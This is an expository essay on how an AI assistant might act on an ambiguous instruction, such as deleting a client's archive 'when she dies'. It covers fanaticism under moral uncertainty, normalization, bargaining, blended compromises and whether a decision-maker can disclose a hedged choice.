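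The model assistant described by Benavoli and colleagues always leaves decisions to a fully rational person, but it stays under the control of someone who seems to make errors only if it accounts for its own uncertainty about what she wants. Forcing people to choose between options they can't compare can make them seem error-prone, which gives an assistant a false reason to override them. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that assistants must allow for incomplete preferences, which leave some options unranked. Their result is a theorem about idealized agents, and it doesn't show how often people reverse their choices because the options are incomparable rather than because they were careless or changed their minds.

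Suppose Ana's assistant had asked her four times whether she cared more about her privacy or her records, and she had answered "privacy" twice and "records" twice. An assistant that assumed she had a complete ranking might conclude that she valued them about equally and set k near 1. If it had let her answer that she couldn't say, it might have learned that no value of k described her preferences. It could still rule out deleting a random half of the archive, but it would have to choose among the other three options without an exchange rate.

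## Whether an improbable reading with enormous stakes takes over

Even if an assistant can put every reading on one scale, a very improbable reading can control the result. Suppose Ana's assistant considers another reading, D, on which Ana thought of her records as herself and would count as alive for as long as somebody could rebuild her from them. The archive is now Ana, so deleting it would kill her. Encrypting it would also kill her, because nobody could rebuild her without reading the files, and only she could use the key.

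Leaving the archive alone scores 10 on reading D, and everything else scores −10,000. The assistant gives D a weight of 0.001, which it takes from reading B:

| Action | Reading A (0.6) | Reading B (0.399) | Reading D (0.001) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the archive | 10 | 0 | −10,000 | −4.0 |
| Leave it as it is | 0 | 10 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Encrypt it | 7 | 8 | −10,000 | −2.6 |
| Delete a random half | 3 | 3 | −10,000 | −7.0 |

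Leaving the archive alone now ranks first, even though the assistant is 99.9 per cent sure that D is wrong. Any weight on D above about 0.00034, or one in 3,000, would have the same effect. If the loss on D were a thousand times as large, a weight of one in three million would be enough.

Philosophers call it fanaticism when a very improbable view dominates a decision because its stakes are enormous. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* gives the example of a firefighting robot that can either save one collapsed person or break into a room that may hold four people. The robot has 0.99 credence in a utilitarian theory that slightly favours the four, and 0.01 credence in a deontological theory that favours the one person and has scores in the thousands. Because those scores are so large, maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) leads the robot to save the one person. The paper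 objects that people won't trust a machine that can ignore the moral views most of them hold. That objection has less force in Ana's case, where the readings are guesses about one person's wishes.

### How the problem arises

Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that MEC inherits fanaticism from the theory of ordinary risk on which its supporters modelled it. He begins with a case in which MEC seems to work well. Someone can avoid a trivial awkward moment by lying. She has a credence of one third in Kant's ethics and two thirds in classical utilitarianism:

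| Action | Kantian ethics (1/3) | Utilitarianism (2/3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

She should tell the truth, even though she thinks it more likely that she ought to lie, because lying is seriously wrong on one theory and only slightly beneficial on the other.

The same arithmetic goes wrong when the credence is tiny. In another of Baker's examples, a moderate theory with a credence of 0.99999 scores one option at 10 and a second at 5. A fanatical theory with the remaining 0.00001 scores the first at 5 and the second at a million. The second option has the higher expected choiceworthiness, at about 15 to 10. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes sensitivity to stakes and this swamping by an improbable theory as two aspects of the same thing.

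Infinite stakes make matters worse. If the loss on reading D were infinite, the assistant would have to leave the archive alone even if D had only a tiny nonzero weight. But on another possible reading, E, Ana's greatest fear was that somebody would use her records to build a copy of her and torment it forever. If leaving the archive alone is infinitely bad on E, every option has an expected score of minus infinity, and the assistant can't rank them. MacAskill and colleagues accept that infinite stakes would cause this problem in nearly every real decision, which "simply breaks MEC".

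One repair is to choose the option with the best balance between the chance of an infinite gain and the chance of an infinite loss. Baker objects that this rule ignores everything finite, so someone following it would turn down a guaranteed, astronomically good outcome and accept almost certain suffering for a minute chance of an infinite gain. Another repair uses the surreal numbers, in which infinite quantities can be added and subtracted like ordinary ones. This makes the sums well defined, but any ordinary fraction of an infinite quantity still outweighs everything finite.

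Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if the infinite possibilities cancelled out exactly in every case. He argues that fanaticism would, in practice, commit people to constantly searching for tiny differences in the probability of infinite value. Ana's assistant would similarly have to spend its time looking for ever more extreme readings of her instruction.

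### Limiting the scores

The simplest fix is to limit every score. If no score could go below −100, reading D would lower encrypting's total by only 0.1 points, to about 7.3, and encrypting would rank first again.

Baker replies that some plausible moral theories have no such limit. One such theory holds that an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, so each additional happy person adds as much value as the last. He quotes the philosopher Bradley Monton's point that the well-being of one more orphan matters just as much as that of the orphans already counted. Adding a limit would produce a rival theory, and someone with even a small credence in the original would still face its enormous stakes.

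Another approach keeps the theories' scores but makes the decision-maker less responsive to very large numbers. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, for example, lets people adjust probabilities to suit their attitude to risk. A cautious person might square the probability of a gain, so that an even chance of 10 points is worth 2.5 instead of 5. But if the adjusted probability is above zero, a large enough prize still dominates. Caution also makes Ana's case worse, because D threatens a loss. Buchak's method starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement times the adjusted probability of getting it. With squared probabilities, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 points counts as a loss of about 20 points instead of 10.

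The version Baker takes most seriously converts each score x into a utility of 100 × tanh(x/100). This curve barely changes small scores but flattens at 100 and −100. In his example of the fanatical theory, the first option, which the moderate theory favors, now has the higher expected utility, about 10 compared with about 5 for the second.

His first objection is that the curve also hides differences that ought to matter. Suppose one option is worth 100,000 on a theory with credence 0.49, and the other is worth 10,000 on a theory with credence 0.51. The first seems clearly better, but the curve turns both scores into 100, so the second wins by 51 to 49. For Ana's assistant, a limit of this kind would make losing a few treasured records nearly as bad as killing her.

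He also points out that anyone unsure about morality should be unsure whether this attitude to risk is correct. If they give some credence to plain MEC, the fanatical option's enormous expected choiceworthiness may outweigh everything else when they choose between the two methods. A defender could answer that people should follow the correct decision theory even if they are unsure which one it is, a possibility Baker leaves open.

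### Leaving out what one knows to be false

Some philosophers think people can leave a possibility out of their calculations if they know it is false, even if they can't give it a probability of exactly zero. In the case known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. Perhaps you know he is lying, so you can keep the wallet.

Baker doubts that people know that high-stakes moral theories are false. Serious philosophers have defended absolute bans on certain acts, and others argue that our choices now matter enormously because they affect future generations. Any theory also has amplified versions, under which the same acts are right but all the stakes are multiplied by some number. No argument about which acts are right can distinguish a theory from its amplified versions, so it is hard to claim to know that all the extreme ones are false.

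This argument is weaker for wishes, because Ana's behaviour can be evidence of how much she cared. If she had cared a thousand times more about her records than about her privacy, she would probably have made backups, paid for better storage or mentioned the archive in her cryonics contract. An assistant that finds none of these can reasonably treat the amplified reading as much less likely than the ordinary one.

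### Giving every reading the same spread

Normalization also removes the swamping. If the assistant measures each score from its reading's average and gives all three readings the same variance over the four options, it gets these results:

| Action | Reading A | Reading B | Reading D | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the archive | 1.31 | −1.33 | −0.58 | 0.26 |
| Leave it as it is | −1.31 | 1.20 | 1.73 | −0.31 |
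| Encrypt it | 0.53 | 0.69 | −0.58 | 0.59 |
| Delete a random half | −0.53 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.54 |

Encrypting wins again. But D's column would be the same whether its bad outcomes scored −10 or −1 billion, so the rule no longer reflects that the decision matters far more on D than on A.

This becomes alarming when D is a serious possibility. If B and D each have a weight of 0.2, the normalized rule favours deleting the archive (0.41) over encrypting it (0.34), despite a one-in-five chance that deletion will kill Ana. Deleting and encrypting are equally bad under D, so moving weight from B to D mainly removes a reason to prefer encrypting.

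Baker illustrates the same fault with someone evenly split between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a humorous religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski* that tells people to take it easy. Normalization gives the two views equal influence, but such a person should surely put much more effort into helping others than into bowling.

His criticism applies most directly to rescaling within a single decision. If the assistant sets the scale over many decisions, one of them can still be unusually important under a particular reading. Suppose the scores on every reading span 10 points in 99 other decisions, and only the archive decision has enormous stakes under D. Equalizing the average range shrinks D's scores to one eleventh of their original size. With a weight of 0.001, D then lowers the score for encrypting by about 0.9 points, and encrypting still comes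 first. D would determine the choice if its weight were above about 0.004. Setting the scale over many decisions seems a better compromise, though unrelated decisions again affect each other.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* proposes two other rules, comparing options by their trimmed average or by their median. If the assistant trims the most extreme 5 per cent of the weight from each end of every option's scores, D drops out and encrypting scores highest. But D would also drop out if it had a weight of 0.04, so the assistant would disregard a 4 per cent chance of killing Ana. The median is more resistant to extreme scores but leaves out even more. Because reading A has more than half the weight, each option's median is its score on A, and the assistant deletes the archive, as it would under the best-reading rule.

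### Is this a problem for everyone?

MacAskill and colleagues' main reply is that fanaticism is also a problem for uncertainty about facts. People should give some probability to an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers, or to future science producing astronomically good outcomes. Decision theorists don't have a fully satisfactory way to handle such possibilities, but the best solution will probably work for moral theories too. MacAskill and Ord add that they can leave the problem to decision theory because their main claim is only that moral and factual uncertainty should be treated the same way.

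MacAskill and colleagues consider two responses suggested by Jacob Ross and reject both. The first is to accept the fanatical conclusion that an improbable theory with enormous stakes should decide what to do, and the second is to say that nobody should give extreme theories more than an infinitesimal credence. They think the second would be overconfident, because philosophers such as Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe seem to have held absolutist views. They prefer to question how such theories get their scores. A theory that forbids lying absolutely may only rank actions, without making lying infinitely worse than anything else. If so, the agent can use the Borda rule, which keeps a small credence in the theory from dominating.

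Baker argues that the remedies decision theorists have proposed for fanaticism don't transfer easily to moral theories. Rival approaches such as My Favourite Theory don't need a remedy, which he counts in their favour. He thinks that simply accepting fanaticism would make studying high-stakes theories, including religious and mystical ones, a top priority.

MacAskill and colleagues have the stronger argument in the case of wishes, because doubt about a wish's definite meaning is ordinary factual doubt. Anyone who makes decisions under risk already faces the problem of improbable possibilities with enormous stakes, whatever they think about moral uncertainty.

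They also defend letting high stakes count. Critics complain that MEC is too demanding, because even a small credence in Singer's view seems to oblige people in rich countries to give away much of their income. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this depends on how small the credence is and how much is at stake. They estimate that saving a child's life costs about $3,200. Most people would think it wrong to refuse to pay that much to save a drowning child, and perhaps even to prevent a one-in-ten chance of a child drowning. That intuition is much less certain when the chance is one in a hundred. By this rough estimate, someone with a credence of at least 0.1 in Singer's view should give, while someone with less than 0.01 may keep the money. By the same reasoning, Ana's assistant would have to justify the −10,000 before using it.

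### Why bargaining offers only partial protection

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that bargaining between representatives is "not completely immune" to the problem, even though multiplying a reading's scores doesn't change the deal. They are also unsure that fanaticism is always a fault. Their example is Heiyau, who is almost certain that insects can't suffer. She still devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them, just in case, because about 10 million trillion insects are alive at any time.

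An improbable reading can determine the outcome of a bargain if failing to agree would be disastrous on the probable one. Suppose only readings A and D are in play, with weights of 0.999 and 0.001, and the assistant can either delete the archive or leave it alone. If the representatives fail to agree, somebody will publish the archive, which scores −10,000 on A but is no worse than deletion on D. The Nash solution is then to leave the archive alone, which D favors, because A's representative has so much to lose if there is no deal.

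If the assistant does nothing when the representatives disagree, D's representative doesn't even need this threat. It can veto every change, as B's could in the earlier example, however small D's weight is and however little is at stake. Bargaining protects Ana from exaggerated scores only if the assistant has a good reason for what it chooses to do when there is no deal.

### How much can matter to one person

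Makins argues that swamping occurs because MEC takes its values from moral theories and ignores what the decision-maker wants. He proposes asking how much she would desire each option if a theory were true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. Fulfilment scores based on what Ana would have given up for each outcome already work this way, and they allow a check on reading D that moral theories don't.

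In an earlier example, Ana would have paid £200 for the ten-point difference between deleting the archive and leaving it alone on reading A, so a point is worth £20 and a loss of 10,000 points is worth £200,000. Many people would pay more than that to stay alive. On readings A and B together, encrypting the archive beats leaving it alone by about 3.4 points, or £68. By leaving it alone, the assistant refuses to take a one-in-a-thousand risk of killing Ana for a benefit worth £68 to her, which looks more like ordinary caution than fanaticism.

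Her choices can also set an upper limit on the stakes. Suppose she would have accepted a one-in-a-million risk of death to save £5, which is worth a quarter of a point. Death then can't have been worse for her than a loss of 250,000 points. If that is the worst that can happen on reading D, D can't change the decision to encrypt unless its weight is above about one in 74,000. The limit would be rough, because people are inconsistent about small risks, but it would be based on Ana's own choices instead of a general rule about rational scores.

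The method can also give a finite score to a wish that sounds absolute. MacAskill and Ord observe that if a ban on killing allows an exception when killing one person would save ten thousand, it is natural to treat the wrongness of killing as equal to the value of those ten thousand lives. If Ana had said that nobody must ever touch her archive, the assistant could look for the point at which she would have made an exception.

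Some wishes have no upper limit on what is at stake. Ana might have asked the assistant to use her fortune to do as much good as possible, believing that each additional happy life matters as much as the last. An improbable reading of her request could then involve billions of lives, and her choices about her own safety would not limit that reading's score.

### Dropping the least likely readings

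An assistant could also ignore every reading below some weight. Systems such as REVOIR do something similar by default, since they weigh only a few hypotheses, which might not include reading D.

Baker summarizes several objections to ignoring small probabilities. Someone who ignores them would treat a gamble that almost certainly yields a penny, but carries a tiny chance of doom, as a free penny. Depending on the details, she may also be vulnerable to money pumps or have circular preferences. A cut-off for readings also brings back the problem of how to count them. If the assistant drops every reading with a weight below 0.001, it considers D when D is one reading with a weight of 0.001, but ignores it when D is split into two versions with weights of 0.0005 each.

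The choice of cut-off matters more for a company than for a single executor. If a million people were in Ana's position and the weight of 0.001 were accurate, ignoring D and encrypting every archive would kill about a thousand of them.

A better reason to drop a reading is that it couldn't change the decision. With a ceiling of 250,000 points, the assistant can safely ignore a version of D with a weight of one in a million, unless many similar readings support the same option. The right cut-off therefore depends on the stakes and on how far the best option leads the others. A fixed limit on the number of hypotheses saves computing time but doesn't account for either.

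### Suggesting an extreme reading

If a rule responds to enormous stakes, people have a reason to invent them. Suppose D has a weight of only 0.0001, too small to affect the decision when the loss is 10,000 points. Ana's sister, who wants to keep the archive, tells the assistant that Ana once called the archive her real self. The assistant thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the sister would say this if D were correct, and a 30 per cent chance that she would say it if D were wrong. By Bayes' rule, the weight of D rises to about 0.0003, which is still slightly too small to change the decision. But if the sister adds that Ana cared ten times as much as the assistant had supposed, and the assistant raises the loss to match, it will leave the archive alone.

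Someone who wanted the archive destroyed could do the same with reading E. If the assistant accepted both people's figures, its decision might depend on who named the larger number.

The assistant can protect itself by basing the scores on Ana's own choices and by asking how well each reading explains what she said. Reading D explains it badly, because if Ana couldn't be dead while her archive existed, an instruction to delete it when she died could never take effect. Suppose D had a probability of 0.01 before she spoke, and someone who meant D would have given this instruction only once in 10,000 times. With the earlier estimates of 30 and 20 per cent for readings A and B, D's weight falls to about four in a million. Even if the sister's claim triples that weight and the loss is at the ceiling of 250,000 points, D lowers the score for encrypting by only about 3 points, and encrypting stays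 slightly ahead.

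## When a compromise fulfils none of the readings

The action with the highest expected fulfilment can be one that the person didn't ask for on any reading, such as encrypting Ana's archive. A compromise like this can fail on every reading at once, and how likely that is depends mostly on how the assistant arrives at it.

An assistant can score each whole action on every reading, or it can blend, mixing what the readings recommend without scoring the result.

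### Mixing what the readings recommend

The blend in the original table, deleting a random half of the archive, scores 3 on each reading, below the 5 you would get by averaging the scores for deleting and keeping. The remaining files can still embarrass Ana if reading A is correct, and the gaps make them less useful as records if reading B is correct.

More generally, suppose a mixture gives a share *s* to action *a* and the rest to action *b*. Mixing loses nothing on reading *r* only if:

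*F*(mixture, *r*) ≥ *s* × *F(a, r)* + (1 − *s*) × *F(b, r)*

Many mixtures don't meet this condition, but splitting £10,000 between two animal shelters usually does, because half the money tends to do at least half the good.

Kaczmarek and colleagues give an extreme example called Mining Safari. Ten giraffes are in shaft A of a flooding mine, and twenty canaries are in shaft B. Blocking one shaft saves the animals inside it and drowns the others. If you block neither, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. If you divide the bricks between the shafts, the water washes debris into both and kills every animal. You are evenly split between Peter Singer's view that all creatures with moral standing count equally and Shelly Kagan's view that canaries count for less, here a quarter as much as giraffes. If a giraffe's life is worth one point on both views, the scores are:

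| Action | Singer's view | Kagan's view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Block neither | 18 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who divided the bricks in proportion to her confidence would choose the option that both views rank last. Leaving both shafts open is also a compromise, but it saves most of the animals whichever view is correct.

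The published table gives 16 and 8 for blocking neither shaft, which doesn't match the description. Six giraffes and twelve canaries are worth 18 points on Singer's view and 6 + 12/4 = 9 on Kagan's, and no whole numbers of animals would give 16 and 8. The error changes what MEC recommends. With the published figures, blocking neither shaft averages 12, so blocking shaft B comes first. With the corrected figures, blocking neither comes first, and it would still do so if a canary's life, rather than a giraffe's, were worth the same on both views. Bargaining, which Kaczmarek and colleagues favour, leaves both shafts open with either set of figures.

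Blending can fail even when the mixture is worth exactly the average of its ingredients. In another of their examples, Procreation, Jane is evenly split between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which condemns creating anyone. She can give her savings to a fertility charity, a contraception charity or a charity that provides bed nets against malaria. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the shares she gives to each, her donation is worth:

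Total utilitarianism: 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*

Anti-natalism: −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*

If Jane splits her money equally between fertility and contraception, the donations cancel out and she scores 0 on both theories, the same as if she had done nothing. Giving everything to the malaria charity scores 3 on both. MEC also recommends the malaria charity, and would do so for any confidence in utilitarianism between 35 and 65 per cent. An assistant would make the same mistake as Jane if it spent half of Ana's money on finding and deleting copies of her archive and the other half on making new ones.

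Giving each theory an imagined representative who knew what the other wanted wouldn't help, because each would still prefer to fund its own favourite charity whatever the other did. Derek Parfit called this an Each-We Dilemma, in which everyone does the best they can individually but they do worse together. To avoid it, the representatives have to make an agreement, as they do in the bargaining model, or someone has to score the combined result.

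### Averaging two safe movements

The same problem arises when a person and a robot steer together. A common method called linear blending averages their commands:

Combined command = K_h × (person's command) + K_R × (robot's command)

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, points out that the average of two safe paths can be unsafe. Suppose someone in a powered wheelchair steers to pass one metre to the left of a pillar, while the software plans to pass one metre to the right. If the two paths are averaged with equal weights (K_h = K_R = 0.5), the chair drives into the pillar.

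Trautman also shows when averaging makes sense. If the robot's possible paths form a single bell curve around the highest-rated one, the best balance between that curve and the person's command is a weighted average of the two. But a pillar creates two good paths with a bad one between them. Trautman's method therefore considers all the robot's possible paths and multiplies the rating of each by how closely it agrees with what the person seems to want. Suppose the path to the right of the pillar is rated 0.6, the path to the left 0.4 and the path straight ahead 0. The left path matches the person's command, so its agreement is 1, while the right path's agreement is 0.14. The left path then scores 0.4, the right path about 0.08 and the path into the pillar 0, so the robot goes left.

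Here the system blends a person's command with a machine's plan, rather than two readings of one instruction. But Javdani and colleagues attribute the failure to the system never evaluating the action it will actually carry out, which is true of any blend. Their own robot, which weighs every possible goal, avoids this by choosing its movement in light of the person's command.

Evaluating the whole action doesn't guarantee that a good compromise exists. If two objects are 20 centimetres apart and a robot hand is 30 centimetres back from their midpoint, moving 10 centimetres forward brings it about 9 centimetres closer to both. If the hand starts at the midpoint, as in the earlier example, no movement brings it closer to both. Averaging the movements towards the two objects would also move the hand forward from the first position and keep it still at the second. Blending can therefore produce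 a good hedge, but only in some layouts.

Linear blending has remained popular despite these criticisms. Javdani and colleagues attributed this to the method being simple, needing little computing power and working well in practice. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) still describes it as a frequent starting point for combining human and robot control, and notes that other researchers have applied Trautman's framework to wheelchair navigation.

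### Choices made one at a time

An assistant can score each action as a whole and still go wrong over a series of them, because a later action may change what an earlier one achieves. Suppose the assistant encrypts Ana's archive, and the only key is on a device in her flat. Ana also asked it to clear out the flat when she died. Months later it compromises again, putting her furniture and papers into storage but destroying her old electronics in case they hold private data. Each choice seems reasonable by itself, but together they leave Ana's estate paying to store files that nobody can open. Deleting the archive at the start would have been better on both readings, because her records are now lost anyway.

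Interpreting an instruction one word at a time can also mislead an assistant. The legal scholar Courtney Cox describes a similar problem for judges in an article on whether machines should make legal decisions. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, adapts it from work by Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager on courts with several members. Suppose Ana's assistant has to decide whether a folder of letters belongs to the "private archive" that it should delete when she dies, and it considers three equally likely readings:

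| Reading | Is Ana dead? | Is the folder private? | Delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |

If the assistant settles each question separately, it finds a two-thirds probability that Ana is dead and a two-thirds probability that the folder is private. It therefore deletes the folder, although it should keep the folder under two of the three readings. It can avoid this mistake by scoring the deletion under each complete reading.

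The assistant can avoid this problem in a series of choices by scoring whole plans, which was also one answer to Elga's puzzle about putting off a random choice. But it has to decide how much each plan should cover. Cox (2023), in *The Uncertain Judge*, raises this question for judges, whose past decisions bind them and others. Cox (2025), in *Super-Dicta*, settles on one decision at a time as a starting point. If a judge took each legal issue separately, the outcome could depend on their order, while choosing a theory for a whole career would require too much foresight. For Ana's assistant, a sensible plan might cover every instruction that depends on the word "die".

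New evidence can still leave the assistant with actions that together fit no single reading. Suppose it gives Ana's piano to her sister, as Ana wanted to happen when she died, and then finds a diary that strongly supports reading B. It should now keep the archive, even though it will have treated Ana as dead for one purpose and alive for another. Deleting the archive would be consistent with giving away the piano, but if reading B is correct, it would be a second mistake.

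### Explaining a hedge

A hedge may be hard to explain to the person it serves, because the assistant can't say "this is what you asked for". Cox's articles describe judges who face a similar difficulty.

In *The Uncertain Judge*, a conscientious judge knows the facts and the law but is unsure which "jurisprudence" is correct, Cox's term for a complete theory of what a judge ought to do, all things considered. Cox rejects simply following the most credible theory, for much the same reasons that count against My Favourite Theory. Cox also distinguishes what the judge ought to do according to the correct theory from what it is rational for her to do given her doubts. Ana's sister could likewise accept that encrypting the archive was reasonable while insisting that Ana had asked for something else.

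*Super-Dicta* asks whether such a judge can reveal how she reached her decision. Judge Aidos is hearing an appeal by a software company that copied the menu commands of a rival's program. She is torn between three theories, which score her possible rulings as follows:

| Ruling | Theory 1 (0.7) | Theory 2 (0.2) | Theory 3 (0.1) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copying infringed copyright | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
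| Copyright doesn't cover the commands | 10 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| The copying was fair use | 8 | 10 | 5 | 8.1 |

If she maximizes the expected score, she rules that the copying was fair use, although a different ruling is better under the theory she finds most credible. Her written opinion explains why the copying was fair use, but she chose that ruling because it scored 8.1 instead of 8. Cox uses this method only as an illustration and doesn't endorse it.

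If Judge Aidos tried to be more open by writing that the copying was *probably* fair use, she would be making a different ruling, which may be wrong on every theory she takes seriously. Each theory implies either that the copying was fair use or that it wasn't, not that it probably was. The ruling could also change the law, since later courts might have to ask how confident a judge must be instead of whether the copying was fair. Cox concludes that when judges respond rationally to such doubts, their opinions can be transparent or objective, but not both.

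The 2026 article gives a starker example. A researcher named Turner takes control of a runaway driverless car and steers it into a cyclist to save a crowd. The cyclist sues, and Judge Mann is evenly split between two theories, one clearly favouring the cyclist and the other Turner. A wrong ruling would be equally serious under either theory, so it is rational for him to toss a coin. But the case has an obvious answer under each theory, so a ruling that admitted to the coin toss would be wrong under both, and he should not disclose it. Cox concludes that a rational human judge may not give his real reasons, and uses this to challenge the argument that people should make legal decisions because machines can't give theirs. The article also warns that building a fixed objective into a machine can prevent it from accounting for this kind of doubt.

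These arguments are strongest for courts, where the stated reason is part of the ruling and affects later cases. Even there, *Super-Dicta* does not claim to prove that disclosure is always self-defeating, and it notes that people making ordinary moral decisions generally don't have to give reasons. Ana's assistant is in a better position than Judge Mann. Telling a revived Ana, "I wasn't sure whether you meant this to count as death, so I locked the files instead of deleting them," makes the files no less private or complete, and she can follow that explanation without seeing any weights or scores. Deleting a random half of the files would be much harder to justify.

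An explanation can still do harm if it reaches the wrong person. Telling Ana's sister about an encrypted archive might reveal that Ana had something to hide. If this lowered the score on reading A by more than about 2.3 points, encrypting the archive and telling the sister would have lower expected fulfilment than deleting it. The assistant could then decline to discuss the archive, but it shouldn't give a false reason, such as claiming to know what Ana meant.

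### Checkerboard laws

Splitting the difference also faces an objection of principle. In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines a legislature that settles a dispute over abortion by making it a crime only for women born in even-numbered years. Most people would reject such a "checkerboard" law, even though each side gets part of what it wants and might prefer this to losing completely. Dworkin's explanation is that the law lacks integrity, because the state can defend its treatment of one group only by appealing to a principle that it rejects for the other.

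This objection has little force against encrypting Ana's archive. A checkerboard law treats some people worse than others without a good reason, whereas here only one person gave the instruction and the assistant treats all her files alike. Deleting a random half of the archive would be more like a checkerboard law, because it would keep one letter and destroy a similar one, but letters have no claim to equal treatment.

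Following different views on different questions can also be reasonable. In the earlier case of Jenny's two choices, the best combination followed common sense about killing and utilitarianism about the money. A plan that gives the piano away and keeps the archive could be just as sensible, because Ana's sister could return the piano but nobody could restore the archive.

The objection is much stronger against a company that serves many people. Suppose it has 1,000 customers in Ana's position and divides them at random in proportion to the weights, deleting 600 archives and keeping 400. People with the same wishes would get opposite treatment, and the company could give no reason to those whose records it deleted. If it encrypted every archive, it would treat them all alike and do better on both readings than the random split.

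Another reply to Dworkin's objection is that people knowingly hedge in their own affairs. Someone may keep a part-time job while starting a business, and parents who can't decide whether to have another child may keep the cot in the attic. Ana did something similar when she left instructions for her death and also paid a company to preserve her body. These people have prepared for more than one future without betraying a principle, and they can change their plans when they learn more.

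But they chose to hedge, whereas Ana's assistant would be doing it on her behalf without her choosing it. Her cryonics contract is some evidence that she would accept this. Another person might hate having locked files sit on a server and prefer that the assistant pick one reading and risk being wrong. For that person, encryption would deserve a lower score on reading A. If that score fell below about 4.7, with the original weights and encryption still scoring 8 on reading B, the assistant should delete the archive.
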